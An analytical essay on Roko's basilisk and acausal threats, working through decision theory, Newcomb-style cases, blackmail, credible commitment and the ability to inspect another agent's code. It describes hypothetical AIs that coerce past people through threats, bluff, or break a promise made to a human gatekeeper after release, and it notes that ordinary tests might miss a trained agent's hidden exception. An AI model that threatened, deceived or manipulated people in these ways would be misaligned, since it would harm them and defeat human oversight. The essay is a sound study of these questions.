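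Other work on causal decision theory makes a similar distinction. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), the causal reasoner knows that she will want to take both boxes, but she signs a contract to stop herself only if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that if the predictor had based its prediction on the player's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner planning at any later time would still choose both boxes.

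The AI would make an exception for old predictions because, from its own point of view, the old predictor has already filled the boxes. Agents that always take one box get rich, but as the AI sees it, an agent without the exception would give up $1,000 for nothing. In the punisher's case, the exception saves a billionth of a world, which is a small fraction but still an enormous amount to keep by adding one condition to a program.

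Soares and Fallenstein think this exception is a serious defect because other agents can exploit it. In their "Retro Blackmail" case, a researcher has an AI's original code and can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides. If it were the kind of agent that would use this chance to make itself refuse, he could see this in the original code and wouldn't release the virus.

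A causal reasoner doesn't take the chance to commit to refusing. It reasons that it can't affect what the researcher concludes from its old code, and that if he releases the virus, paying $100 million will be better than losing $150 million. If it is sure that he will expect it to pay, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being made to refuse.

This defect hurts the AI when it is a target, but it would protect people when the AI is the punisher. People who made their choices before the AI rewrote itself would be in the same position as the researcher with the old code. The new agent would regard their choices as fixed and would have no reason to punish them.

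### The exchange of 2026

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a discussion in which a LessWrong user called Tailcalled used this point against the finite-cost version of Roko's argument. The post's author had suggested that acausal threats might be *instrumentally convergent*, meaning that agents with very different goals would all find them useful. Tailcalled agreed that a capable agent might rewrite itself to make acausal deals, but said that "the convergence only extends to deals that start in the future".

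Rewriting itself can't make the punisher's threats credible to the people it needs. Anyone who could help bring it into existence has to act before it exists, and so before it can rewrite itself. After the rewrite, it could make credible threats against people who come later, but their choices can't affect whether it exists, because it already does.

The rewriting can affect a target's behavior only if it influenced what the target expected, so dates alone don't determine whom it can affect. Someone born a century later who knew the AI only from a description of its old code would also be unaffected.

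The author replied that Tailcalled is right if convergence means causal usefulness, but wrong otherwise. The AI cannot causally influence people who lived before it, but it might influence them acausally, as in Newcomb's problem, where the same decision process determines both the player's choice and the prediction. If so, a policy of punishing could be useful to an AI whose goal was to exist in as many universes as possible.

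This reply confuses what an agent cares about with what it thinks it can affect. A causal reasoner could care about every universe and still believe that punishing someone in its own would not affect the others. Giving it a wider goal doesn't change its decision theory. The policy looks useful only to an agent that already counts acausal effects, so the reply doesn't explain why a causal reasoner would start counting them.

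The reply does show that Tailcalled's argument depends on which decision theory the AI starts with. An AI that had always used a policy-based theory would never have switched to it, so it would have no reason to treat earlier people differently. Tailcalled accepted that such agents are possible and could be highly effective, but doubted that one would arise unless somebody designed it.

Soares and Fallenstein want designers to find a better decision theory than the one a causal reasoner would choose for itself, partly so that AIs can't be blackmailed through their old code. An AI built to that standard would not ignore a prediction just because it was made in the past. Work that protects AIs from threats could therefore remove one reason to think an AI would never carry out a threat against people in its past.

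Training might also produce an AI of this kind by accident. An agent that makes an exception for old predictions would behave the same as one that doesn't in every situation that began after the exception took effect. Ordinary tests would probably not distinguish them, so even if the AI passed, we would have little evidence of how it would treat people who lived before it.

### A punisher that might be a prediction

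The April 2026 post also suggests that policy-based reasoning is a natural extension of causal reasoning, because the player in Newcomb's problem might be inside the predictor's simulation. Cooper and colleagues examine this idea in detail. A causal reasoner who thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulated player should take one box. That gains the real player $1 million if she is simulated and loses her $1,000 if she isn't, so on average it is worth $499,500 more than taking both boxes.

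A punisher could reason in the same way without changing its decision theory. Suppose the target simulates the punisher and complies only if the simulated punisher punishes. If the punisher thinks it might be the simulation, and cares about what the real punisher gets, punishing gains 50 units if it is simulated and loses 5 if it isn't. It should punish if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above 1 in 11.

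But the simulation would have to be inside a human target's head. A powerful AI could rule out being in such a simulation by instantly multiplying two 50-digit numbers, since a person imagining an AI couldn't supply the answer. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate the agent. Their reason is that the prediction will match what the agent does, but a person's vague idea of a future AI may not match anything the AI does.

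Their mathematical results also require the prediction to change smoothly with the agent's policy. A target's response jumps if she complies as soon as the risk of punishment passes her critical risk. Cooper and colleagues show that, in some cases with jumps, no reasonable way of assigning these probabilities always lets a causal reasoner follow the policy that was best beforehand.

A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* proposed settling such questions by writing the reasoning as a computer program. In the two-move game, if the programmer enters the target's choice as a fixed fact, punishing is worth minus 5 and not punishing is worth zero, so the punisher doesn't punish. If the programmer enters a rule that makes the target's choice depend on the punisher's policy, a policy of punishing is worth 50 and the alternative is worth zero, so the punisher adopts the policy of punishing.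 The program can't show which entry is correct, because that depends on how the target forms her beliefs about the punisher.

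## What changes when the target cannot check

Suppose the punisher has overcome the temptation to let defiers off, either because something has bound it or because it follows a policy-based theory. It will then act on whichever policy would have been best before its targets chose. It can punish the people who defied it, or leave them alone and still benefit from any fear they felt. If targets can't tell which policy it has, both bring it the same help, and the second uses no resources.

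The punisher in an acausal threat can bluff by doing nothing, because it sends no message. An ordinary bluffer has to act, as a robber does when he points an unloaded gun at somebody. Any fear that helps the punisher to exist arises before it exists, and people can't take back their help when it fails to punish anyone.

### Compliance that depends on the truth

*Responsiveness* is the fraction of the gain from compliance that depends on the threat being true, not just believed. If 1,000 people would help a punisher that really punishes, and 990 of them would also help one that bluffs, responsiveness is 1 in 100. The punisher would get help from those 990 people even if it were bluffing, so it can't count their help as a return on punishing.

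Before the fact, punishing seemed to pay if *g* × *V* was greater than *p* × *c*. That condition credits the policy with all the help that frightened people give. If *r* is responsiveness, the condition for real punishment is

*r* > (*p* × *c*) / (*g* × *V*)

In the running example, the gain is 100,000 times the cost, so real punishment is worthwhile only if responsiveness is above 1 in 100,000. If a million people comply and each contributes equally to the gain, the punisher breaks even if ten of them would have defied a bluffer.

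That is a low bar, but it rises quickly if punishing uses more resources:

| Share of a world that punishing uses up | Responsiveness needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | All of the gain |

The second row also describes a punisher that can punish almost for free but expects to lose a millionth of its resources to retaliation.

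Newcomb's problem involves the same kind of arithmetic. A player who takes one box gives up $1,000 for a chance at $1 million, so she breaks even if her choice raises the chance that the box is full by 1 in 1,000. This happens when the predictor is 50.05 per cent accurate.

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2015 paper on idealised decision theory with Fallenstein, describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills the box without predicting anything. An agent with a policy-based theory takes both boxes, because its choice doesn't affect what is in them. The same agent cooperates with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma but defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. A punisher who follows a policy-based theory therefore doesn't punish as a matter of principle. If a target would comply whatever the punisher did, she is like the rock, and the punisher does better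 by bluffing.

A target can hold a true belief that she would still hold if it were false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right when the room is at 20 degrees, but it would give the same reading in a freezer. Similarly, a target might correctly believe that a future AI would punish her, but if she would have believed the same of a bluffer, the AI gains nothing by making her belief true.

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asks why the AI couldn't decide to punish people on the grounds that doing so makes cooperation slightly more likely. In the running example, a slight increase would be enough. Suppose the reasoning of a million targets is very slightly sensitive to whether the threat is real, so they estimate the net risk at 1 in 1,000 if it is real and 1 in 1,001 if it is a bluff. Their critical risks are spread evenly between zero and 1 in 100. Nearly all of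 them would act the same way in both cases, but about 100 have a critical risk between the two estimates, which is ten times as many people as the punisher needs.

So targets don't have to be good at recognising a real threat. But something other than the punishment has to make their estimates higher when the threat is real, because the punishment comes too late for them to see.

### A commitment nobody sees

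A small game shows what happens when nothing makes the estimates differ. The punisher either commits itself to punishing defiance or doesn't, and the target complies or defies without knowing which. The payoffs come from the two-move game, with the punisher's first in each pair:

| | Target complies | Target defies |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher commits** | 50, −10 | −5, −100 |
| **Punisher doesn't commit** | 50, −10 | 0, 0 |

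It is still a Nash equilibrium for the punisher to commit and the target to comply, so a threat the target cannot verify can in principle work. There is also an equilibrium in which the punisher doesn't commit and the target defies.

The equilibrium with a commitment holds only if the punishment never happens. Suppose 1 per cent of targets defy, out of stubbornness or because they have never heard of the threat. A committed punisher then averages 49.45 units per target, while an uncommitted one averages 49.5 because it gets the same help without punishing anyone. The loss from commitment is small, but it brings the punisher no benefit, and it occurs whenever any targets defy. The punisher therefore drops the commitment, and targets who understand its incentives see this and defy as well.

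Reinhard Selten proposed that a good equilibrium should survive a small chance that players make mistakes. This equilibrium fails his test, because even one target who defies by mistake gives the punisher a reason not to have committed to punishing. The punisher in Roko's argument would face many defiers, since most people who have come across the argument don't seem to have acted on it.

Security agencies face a milder version of the problem when some of their guards are out of sight. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) considers an attacker who can watch a defender for a long time before acting. The defender can build a reputation only for how she uses the guards he can see, and he knows she will use the hidden ones in whatever way is best for her at the time. In one of Conitzer's examples, the defender's payoff is 6.5 if the attacker can observe everything,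 3.5 if he can tell only which of two groups her action belongs to, and 2 if he can observe nothing.

Targets can't tell a committed punisher from a bluffer until someone defies the threat. Conitzer shows that if the other side can't tell any of a player's strategies apart, only Nash equilibria are left, and his solution picks the one that player likes best. For the punisher, that is the equilibrium in which it commits and everyone complies. But this choice depends on the punisher doing equally well whether or not it commits, which stops being true if even one target defies it.

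### An unreliable report

Targets might have some evidence about the punisher, even if it is poor. Economists have studied this case since *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that a player who moves first loses the whole advantage of doing so if the second player's view of the move is even slightly unreliable.

In the punisher's game, suppose each target gets a report on whether the punisher has committed, and the report is right 99 per cent of the time. As before, 1 per cent of targets defy whatever the report says. If the others are certain that the punisher has committed, they will dismiss any contrary report as a mistake and comply. The punisher can then drop its commitment and they will still comply, so they were wrong to be certain. If each side has to follow a fixed plan, the only stable outcome is that the punisher doesn't commit and the targets defy.

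In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that the result depends on those fixed plans. If players can choose at random between their options, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation, provided the noise is small. The second player is then never certain what the first has done, so she has a reason to pay attention to the report.

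In the punisher's game, such an equilibrium makes the punisher indifferent between committing and bluffing. The willing targets all comply if the report says that the punisher has committed, and most of them comply even if it says the opposite:

| How often the report is right | Chance that the punisher has committed | Willing targets who comply after a report of no commitment | Punisher's average payoff |
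|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 11 in 12 | 99.9 per cent | 49.4 |
| 90 per cent | 1 in 2 | 99.9 per cent | 49.4 |
| 60 per cent | 1 in 7 | 99.4 per cent | 49.3 |
| 53 per cent | 1 in 9 | 92 per cent | 47.5 |
| 50 per cent | None | None | 0 |

As the report gets worse, the punisher bluffs more often but gets nearly as much help. With the 99 per cent report, only about 1 in 1,000 of the targets who comply do so because the punisher has really committed. The help gained from those few just offsets the punisher's loss from punishing the 1 per cent who always defy.

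The table is good news for defenders of the threat, because it suggests that very weak evidence can sustain a partly honest threat. But there is a limit. If the report is right less than about 52.4 per cent of the time, the punisher never commits, and a report that is right half the time contains no information at all. The equilibrium is also delicate. A target who has just read that the punisher hasn't committed must be exactly indifferent between complying and defying, and must then comply nearly every time. However accurate the report is, there is still another equilibrium in which nobody commits and every target defies. (Real players don't always follow the theory either. A laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.)

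Checking may also take effort. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, including ones where firms decide one after another how much to produce, even a small cost of observing the first player leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. Someone who already knows what to expect has no reason to look, and if nobody looks, the first player has no reason to do what others expect. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a better outcome for the first player in contests where the second player can buy more or less precise information. Commitment keeps its full value there in an equilibrium with random choices.

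Random checks can work on the punisher too, but only if targets are able to check. Suppose a target can give up 1 unit to find out for certain whether the punisher has committed. There is an equilibrium in which the punisher commits nine times out of ten, about 1 in 990 of the willing targets check, and the rest comply without checking. The few who check keep the punisher mostly honest, much as occasional ticket inspections keep most passengers honest.

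### When hidden commitment goes unrewarded

A punisher that really is committed would want to distinguish itself from bluffers. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) examines whether it could, although the paper is about promises in contracts. In one example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate. After he invests, she can repay him or default, in which case a court gives him her assets. A borrower with few assets has more to gain from defaulting, so her promise is less credible.

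If the investor knows what a borrower owns, a borrower with assets of 0.1 can credibly offer about 9 per cent interest and gets a payoff of 0.083. A borrower with assets of 0.75 or more can offer 50 per cent and gets 0.25, because the investor trusts her with more money. If the investor doesn't know what either of them owns, Li finds that both offer about 9 per cent and get 0.083, so the wealthier borrower gains nothing from being more reliable.

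If both borrowers offered 50 per cent and only the wealthier one would repay, she could do better by offering a lower rate. Suppose the investor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he is dealing with the wealthier borrower. At 50 per cent, he invests 0.2, the wealthier borrower gets 0.1, and the poorer one defaults and gets 0.3. If the wealthier borrower instead offered slightly less than 20 per cent, and the investor took this as a sign that she would repay, he would invest almost as much and her payoff would rise to about 0.16. The poorer borrower would not benefit from offering the lower rate, because she won't pay it, and she would lose slightly because the investment would be smaller.

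The investor should therefore conclude that only the wealthier borrower would make the new offer. This inference relies on the *intuitive criterion*, a rule against attributing a surprising offer to someone who couldn't gain by making it. The rule eliminates every arrangement in which borrowers offer the same terms and only some of them repay, leaving only the offer that even the least reliable borrower would honour.

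The result doesn't apply directly to threats, because promises and threats work differently. If it did, targets would treat every punisher like the least committed one, which wouldn't punish at all, and they would all defy. A borrower has to repay when her promise persuades the investor, whereas a punisher has to punish when its threat fails to deter the target. Li's argument also requires an offer that the investor can see and that attracts reliable borrowers but not unreliable ones. A punisher that doesn't yet exist can't make any offer.

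Without such a signal, the target has to consider how common committed punishers are. In the two-move game, if more than 1 in 10 possible punishers would punish for reasons of their own, such as a taste for revenge, she should comply with all of them. The bluffers then get 50 units from her, just as the committed ones do, without having to punish anyone else who defies, so they have no reason to become committed themselves.

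### What checking would take

Computer programs can sometimes check one another in ways that people can't. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's before choosing a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, both can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player can do better by submitting a different program, so they cooperate even though they play only once.

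A target could use a program to check the punisher's code, complying if the code contained an instruction to punish that nothing else in it could override, and defying otherwise. Against this target, a punisher gains 50 units if committed and nothing if bluffing. All of the gain depends on the threat being true, so responsiveness is 1. This makes the target far more attractive to threaten than someone who can't read code.

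Comparing programs letter by letter is fragile, since one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. No general method can predict what every possible program will do, but a punisher that wanted to be understood could keep its program simple.

Another way to check is to run the other player's program. Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games in which one player can pay to simulate another. They found that simulation can make both players better off if a lack of trust in the simulated player is all that prevents cooperation, but that it makes both worse off in some other games. For the target of a threat, paying for a simulation is like paying 1 unit to find out whether the punisher has committed.

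If both players try to simulate each other, each simulation contains a simulation of the other player, and so on without end. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes the mathematician Andrew Critch, who argues that agents would do better to write proofs about each other. Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove that everyone would cooperate once they had a proof that everyone would. Payor's lemma shows in six lines of logic that agents with this rule do cooperate. The proof needs no simulation, but each agent still has to know what rule the others follow.

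A punisher might prefer not to reveal all of its code, and could in principle reveal only the part that deals with defiers. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have studied agents that can commit to disclosing private information conditionally, for example only if the other side discloses something in return. They show that, under suitable conditions, this lets agents avoid the losses that secrecy would otherwise cause.

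The target would also need to know that the hidden parts couldn't override the part she had seen. Soares suggests that an AI could include a few obscure components that a human can't interpret but another superintelligence can, and keep its bargains only with agents able to read them. Someone who understood 99 per cent of its code might still miss that condition.

All of these methods need something to inspect, and a target today has no code to read, run or write proofs about. Soares adds that anyone who understood an AI well enough to confirm that it would keep a bargain could probably use that understanding to build a better AI. The people best able to verify a punisher's threat would therefore also be well placed to stop the punisher from being built. If a real threat alarmed them into doing so, responsiveness would be negative, and the punisher would do better to bluff even if it could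 punish without using any resources.

### The argument from ignorance

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces Yudkowsky's 2014 statement on the basilisk, in which human ignorance is central. His argument from human ignorance doesn't rely on causal decision theory, unlike his objection that punishing people afterwards gains nothing.

Yudkowsky compares the threat to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, believing the cooperation is mutual. To cooperate safely, each needs strong knowledge of how the other makes decisions. The punisher defects by letting people believe the threat and then not using any resources to carry it out. Yudkowsky wrote that there is "literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge needed" to make themselves a target of real blackmail, even if they were trying to. He also asked why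 anyone would try, since they would only give the AI a reason to carry out its threat.

He said he knew of other obstacles but wouldn't describe them, in case someone found a way around them. Nobody can assess arguments he hasn't published, so they add little to the case. The argument he did publish amounts to a claim that human responsiveness is close to zero, and he gives no number.

Soares makes a similar argument about a promise. He imagines a person who has an AI locked in a box. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will keep its promise to give humanity half of the universe if she releases it. She expects a quarter of the universe on average, so she lets it out. But she would have released any AI that looked the same to her, including one that would keep everything. Keeping the promise would lose the AI half of the universe without making its release any more likely, so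 it breaks the promise.

Soares was then asked whether the AI would spare humanity something much smaller, such as a single star system. This would be such a tiny fraction of the AI's resources that giving it up might be worthwhile even if there were only a minute chance that the person's decision had depended on it. Soares replied that the AI could probably become confident enough to rule out even that chance, because it could study the person and see that she had been looking at the wrong things. A commenter in a later forum discussion about threats reports that Soares gave the same answer when asked whether the probability could really fall below 1 in 10²⁴.

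A fair coin has about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of landing heads 80 times in a row. If responsiveness were that low, punishing would be worthwhile in the running example only if it used less than 1 part in 10²⁸ of a world. For a punisher with the Sun's full output, that limit is about 0.04 watts, far too little to run one human brain at natural efficiency.

Soares presents the figure of 1 in 10²⁴ as a guess, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it. But the argument against punishing only requires responsiveness to be below 1 in 100,000, which is higher than the chance of 17 heads in a row. A reader who finds 1 in 10²⁴ absurdly confident can still think it very likely that fewer than ten people in a million could tell a real punisher from a bluffer.

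The punisher could also examine whatever records survive and punish only the defiers who had been able to tell whether its threat was real. This policy would keep all the help that depended on whether the threat was real, because anyone who couldn't tell would have behaved the same way whatever the policy was. It would also use fewer resources. If nobody could tell, the punisher would have no reason to punish anyone.

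### Understanding only the simple part

The April 2026 forum post argues, in reply to Yudkowsky, that a target doesn't have to understand the whole of a superintelligence, because most of the AI's mind would have nothing to do with whether it punishes people. The decision depends on a short argument about incentives that a human can follow. If the argument is sound, the AI will reach the same conclusion as the target.

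People can sometimes predict a result without inspecting what produces it. Someone who knows nothing about a calculator's circuits can predict that it will show 56 for 7 × 8, and would predict a different answer for a different problem. Similarly, if the question of whether to punish had a single correct answer that both sides could work out, a target's belief could depend on the truth without any inspection. Responsiveness could then be well above 1 in 100,000.

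A bluffer can follow the same short argument and then add a step. After concluding that the threat would frighten people, it asks whether they could have known if it was bluffing. If they couldn't, it saves its resources by not punishing anyone. A target who models only the first part of this reasoning can't distinguish the bluffer from an AI that would punish her, so she will treat them the same way. But the extra step is no harder to understand than the rest, and if she includes it, she will conclude that an AI with these incentives wouldn't punish her.

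The post considers a version of this objection. In a sealed-off part of its mind, as if in a virtual machine, the AI might work through the case for punishing and then ignore the result. The post accepts that this could work under evidential decision theory. But it argues that under a policy-based theory, the same reasoning determines both what the AI should do and what the human thinks it should do. On this view, if the AI can rightly ignore the result, the human was wrong to think the argument was sound.

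That may be true, but the punisher benefits from people's mistakes as much as from their correct conclusions. If a target wrongly thinks the argument is sound and helps the AI, the AI already has her help and has no reason to punish others to make her belief true. The reply shows that a perfect reasoner wouldn't fall for the bluff, but it doesn't show whether real people would.

The post also says that either expectation, that the AI will punish or that it won't, might be self-fulfilling. The AI has a reason to punish if everyone expects it to and their help depends on its doing so, but it has no such reason if nobody expects it to. If both expectations are self-fulfilling, the short argument doesn't determine whether the AI would punish, and a target would need other information to know.

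One argument that the AI would punish is that the idea disturbs many people. Their distress is real, and it is evidence that they believe the threat. It is not evidence that their belief depends on the threat being true, since they are distressed now, whatever any future AI turns out to be like. If a bluffing AI can count on the same fear, their distress favours the answer that the AI would bluff.

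A defender can still argue that ten people in a million would be enough, and that perhaps that many exceptionally careful thinkers can work out what such an AI would do. But if the AI can identify those ten, it needs to punish only people like them. If it can't, it has to punish everyone who defied it, and the ten must be able to tell it from a bluffer. They must also respond to a real threat by helping the AI rather than trying to stop it. Nobody has shown that anyone meets both conditions.

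If the target can't check whether the threat is real, the punisher gains nothing by making it real for her, and she can work this out without knowing anything else about the punisher's mind. This removes the part of *d* that comes from the punisher's wish to influence people like her, but leaves the chance that an AI would punish her for some other reason, such as a taste for revenge. Suppose the AI has a 1 in 10 chance of existing and 1 in 10,000 such AIs would want revenge on people like her. Her risk is then 1 in 100,000. If complying harms her by 1 unit and the punishment harms her by 10,000, the critical risk is 1 in 10,000, ten times her actual risk.

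### Agents that can inspect each other

The argument from ignorance applies to people as they are now. Another commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that threats of this kind probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worries that the same protection won't apply once advanced AI exists. Yudkowsky also allowed for this in his statement, since he thought two AIs that knew each other well enough, and badly wanted to cooperate, might manage to do so with confidence.

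Responsiveness might be high between two AIs that could read each other's code. It would be close to 1 if the target complied only after confirming that the punisher would carry out its threat. In the running example, real punishment would then be worthwhile even if it used up almost a ten-thousandth of a world, nearly 100,000 times the billionth assumed so far. People who relied on such an AI for advice could also lose their protection, since it could check threats for them.

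An AI can't make a credible threat to people who haven't yet created it just because they could inspect it once it exists. It would need targets who could read its code before anyone had run it. An AI designing its own successor might be able to read the successor's code, but it would also be writing that code and could leave the punishment out. The AI would be in a weaker position if a competitor were writing the code and the AI could read the threat but not remove it.

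## Refusing to respond to threats

If two AIs can read each other's code, the punisher can also find out how the target will respond. In the two-move game, the punisher should commit itself only if there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the target will comply. If the target reliably defies threats, the punisher has no reason to make one, so she keeps her 10 units and goes unpunished.

A *refusal policy* is a standing rule of not giving in to threats, adopted so that punishers gain nothing by making them. It is a commitment by the target, and it has the same weakness as the punisher's commitment. If the punisher makes the threat anyway, the target loses 100 units by sticking to the policy when she could have given up 10.

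### Mechanical blackmail

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that incriminates both him and his target. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1 million, unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running. He predicts her choices perfectly and starts the program only if he expects her to pay. She then receives a letter telling her that it is running.

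An agent that follows causal decision theory pays the blackmailer, because she must now choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1 million. An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays for much the same reason. The blackmailer knows this, so he sends letters to both. Either would have paid beforehand for a way to commit herself to refusing.

An agent who follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if her decision rule told her to pay or to refuse. If it told her to pay, the blackmailer would have foreseen that and sent the letter, and she would lose $1,000. If it told her to refuse, he wouldn't have sent the letter. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

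She also refuses if the blackmailer occasionally makes mistakes. If he wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse, refusing loses her $900 on average and paying loses her $1,000. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would lose her $1,100, so she would pay. (The paper says 0.011 per cent here, apparently a misprint.)

She is indifferent at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which is the $1,000 demand divided by the $1 million harm. This rate is her critical risk. If everyone who would pay gets a letter, refusing is the best policy to adopt before any letter arrives, as long as the chance that a refuser gets one by mistake is below the critical risk. In the running example, complying loses 1 unit and the punishment loses 10,000, so the punisher would have to wrongly threaten fewer than 1 in 10,000 refusers. A worse punishment lowers the critical risk, so the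 punisher's predictions must be more accurate for refusal to be safe.

The blackmailer in this story gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1 million if she doesn't, so he has to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that she will pay. A punisher that gives up only a billionth of a world can be far less sure. On the earlier figures, its policy is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 100,000 targets comply. It might identify the refusers and spare them, but with a million targets it would save only a millionth of a billionth of a world on each. If finding out who would refuse used more resources than that, it would do better to threaten everybody.

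Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a letter that contains no threat. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cause $1 million in damage. An honest predictor who knows whether the house has termites writes that he sent the letter because either the house is fine and she will pay him $1,000, or it is infested and she won't. The evidential agent pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is fine. The causal and functional agents refuse, because paying has no effect on the termites. An agent can therefore lose money to a predictor who makes no threat.

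### Refusing once the letter has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed an earlier version of the paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows she will never face such a choice again. He thinks she should obviously pay. She would probably not have been threatened if she were the kind of person who refuses, but he considers this irrelevant because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

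Schwarz also questions whether refusers do better. Suppose 10,000 people would refuse in the mechanical case and 10,000 would pay, and the blackmailer makes mistakes 0.09 per cent of the time. He sends letters to nine refusers, who lose $1 million each, or $9 million in total. The payers lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine would have been $999,000 better off paying. Both comparisons are correct, but the two sides disagree about which one measures rationality.

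A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the person reading the letter may be a hypothetical version of the target, which the blackmailer considers when he predicts her response, and that if she refuses, she is almost certainly hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Even if we grant that the reader may be hypothetical, a causal reasoner should refuse only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that she is. Refusing saves the real target $1,000 if the reader is the prediction, but if she is real, she loses $999,000 more than paying would cost her.

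William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case with higher stakes. A person has to take one of two boxes. Taking the left box will kill her because it contains a bomb, and taking the right box, which is empty, costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, the person should take the left box. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one.

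In a comment, the researcher Abram Demski defends the recommendation by evaluating it as it looks before the prediction is made. A person who always takes the left box saves $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying. Even if she values her life at $1 trillion, her expected loss from that risk is a trillionth of a dollar. Demski thinks anyone who poses such a problem should specify how people come to face it and then judge each policy by the probabilities that process produces.

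MacAskill thinks we can judge both acts and people by causal decision theory, and that the two verdicts can differ. It may be best to be someone who refuses blackmail, even though paying is the right act once the threat has been made. Schwarz similarly suggests that a causal reasoner with a vengeful streak would rather ruin the blackmailer than pay him, so blackmailers avoid her and she doesn't need a new decision theory.

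A July 2026 forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to end the argument by dropping the word "rational". Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance to refuse blackmail. The post proposes a single general commitment to do whatever one would have wanted to be committed to doing, which leads to the same choices as functional decision theory. It says that whether a person could keep such a commitment when her life was at stake is an empirical question.

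The target of an acausal threat receives no letter and can only estimate the net risk. If she puts it below her critical risk, she can refuse without settling this dispute. The dispute matters to her only if she thinks that the risk is higher than that and that her refusal would have made the threat less likely.

### The baron and the countess

Schwarz and MacAskill point out that someone could punish people for following functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* dismisses such cases as unfair, because no theory does well against someone who punishes people for following it. But a punisher might have a good reason to treat people who refuse to respond to threats badly if it hoped to stop others from becoming refusers.

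An example from LessWrong shows how this works. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 units if it came out. The baron wants 10 units from the countess to keep quiet. He considers four tactics, and works out her best reply to each:

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the affair unless she pays | Pay | 10 | −10 |
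| Reveal it only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Never reveal it | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal it | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |

He chooses the first, and she pays. He would lose as much as she would if the secret came out, but this doesn't deter him, because he never expects to reveal it.

The result assumes that the baron chooses his tactic first, knowing that the countess will treat it as fixed and adapt to it. If the countess instead fixed her policy first, she would choose never to pay. The baron would treat that policy as fixed and stay silent, because he would lose 100 and gain nothing by revealing the affair. They can't both have the advantage of choosing first, since each would need the other to adapt.

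A baron who foresaw this could commit to revealing the affair if she didn't pay, *even if she had already committed never to pay*. If she knew about his commitment before making her own, she would give in. If neither knew about the other's commitment, the affair would come out and both would lose 100. A refusal policy therefore protects the countess only if the baron takes it into account when he chooses his own policy.

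"First" need not mean earlier in time. A program has its policy from the moment somebody writes it, even if it doesn't face a threat for years, and another program may or may not take that policy into account. In Roko's argument, the targets act long before the punisher exists, but are supposed to treat its policy as fixed and adapt to it. The punisher could equally well treat their refusal as fixed, since they will already have refused by the time it exists.

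### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo generalised this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers *consequentialists*, meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past bad behaviour created their present options. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the others have committed to.

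The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Agents in such a race would do better as a group if they all learned more about one another before committing. But each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least and is most likely to make a mistake. Kokotajlo worries most about AIs, which might be able to bind themselves simply by altering their code. Humans find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she had no way to bind herself to carry out the threat.

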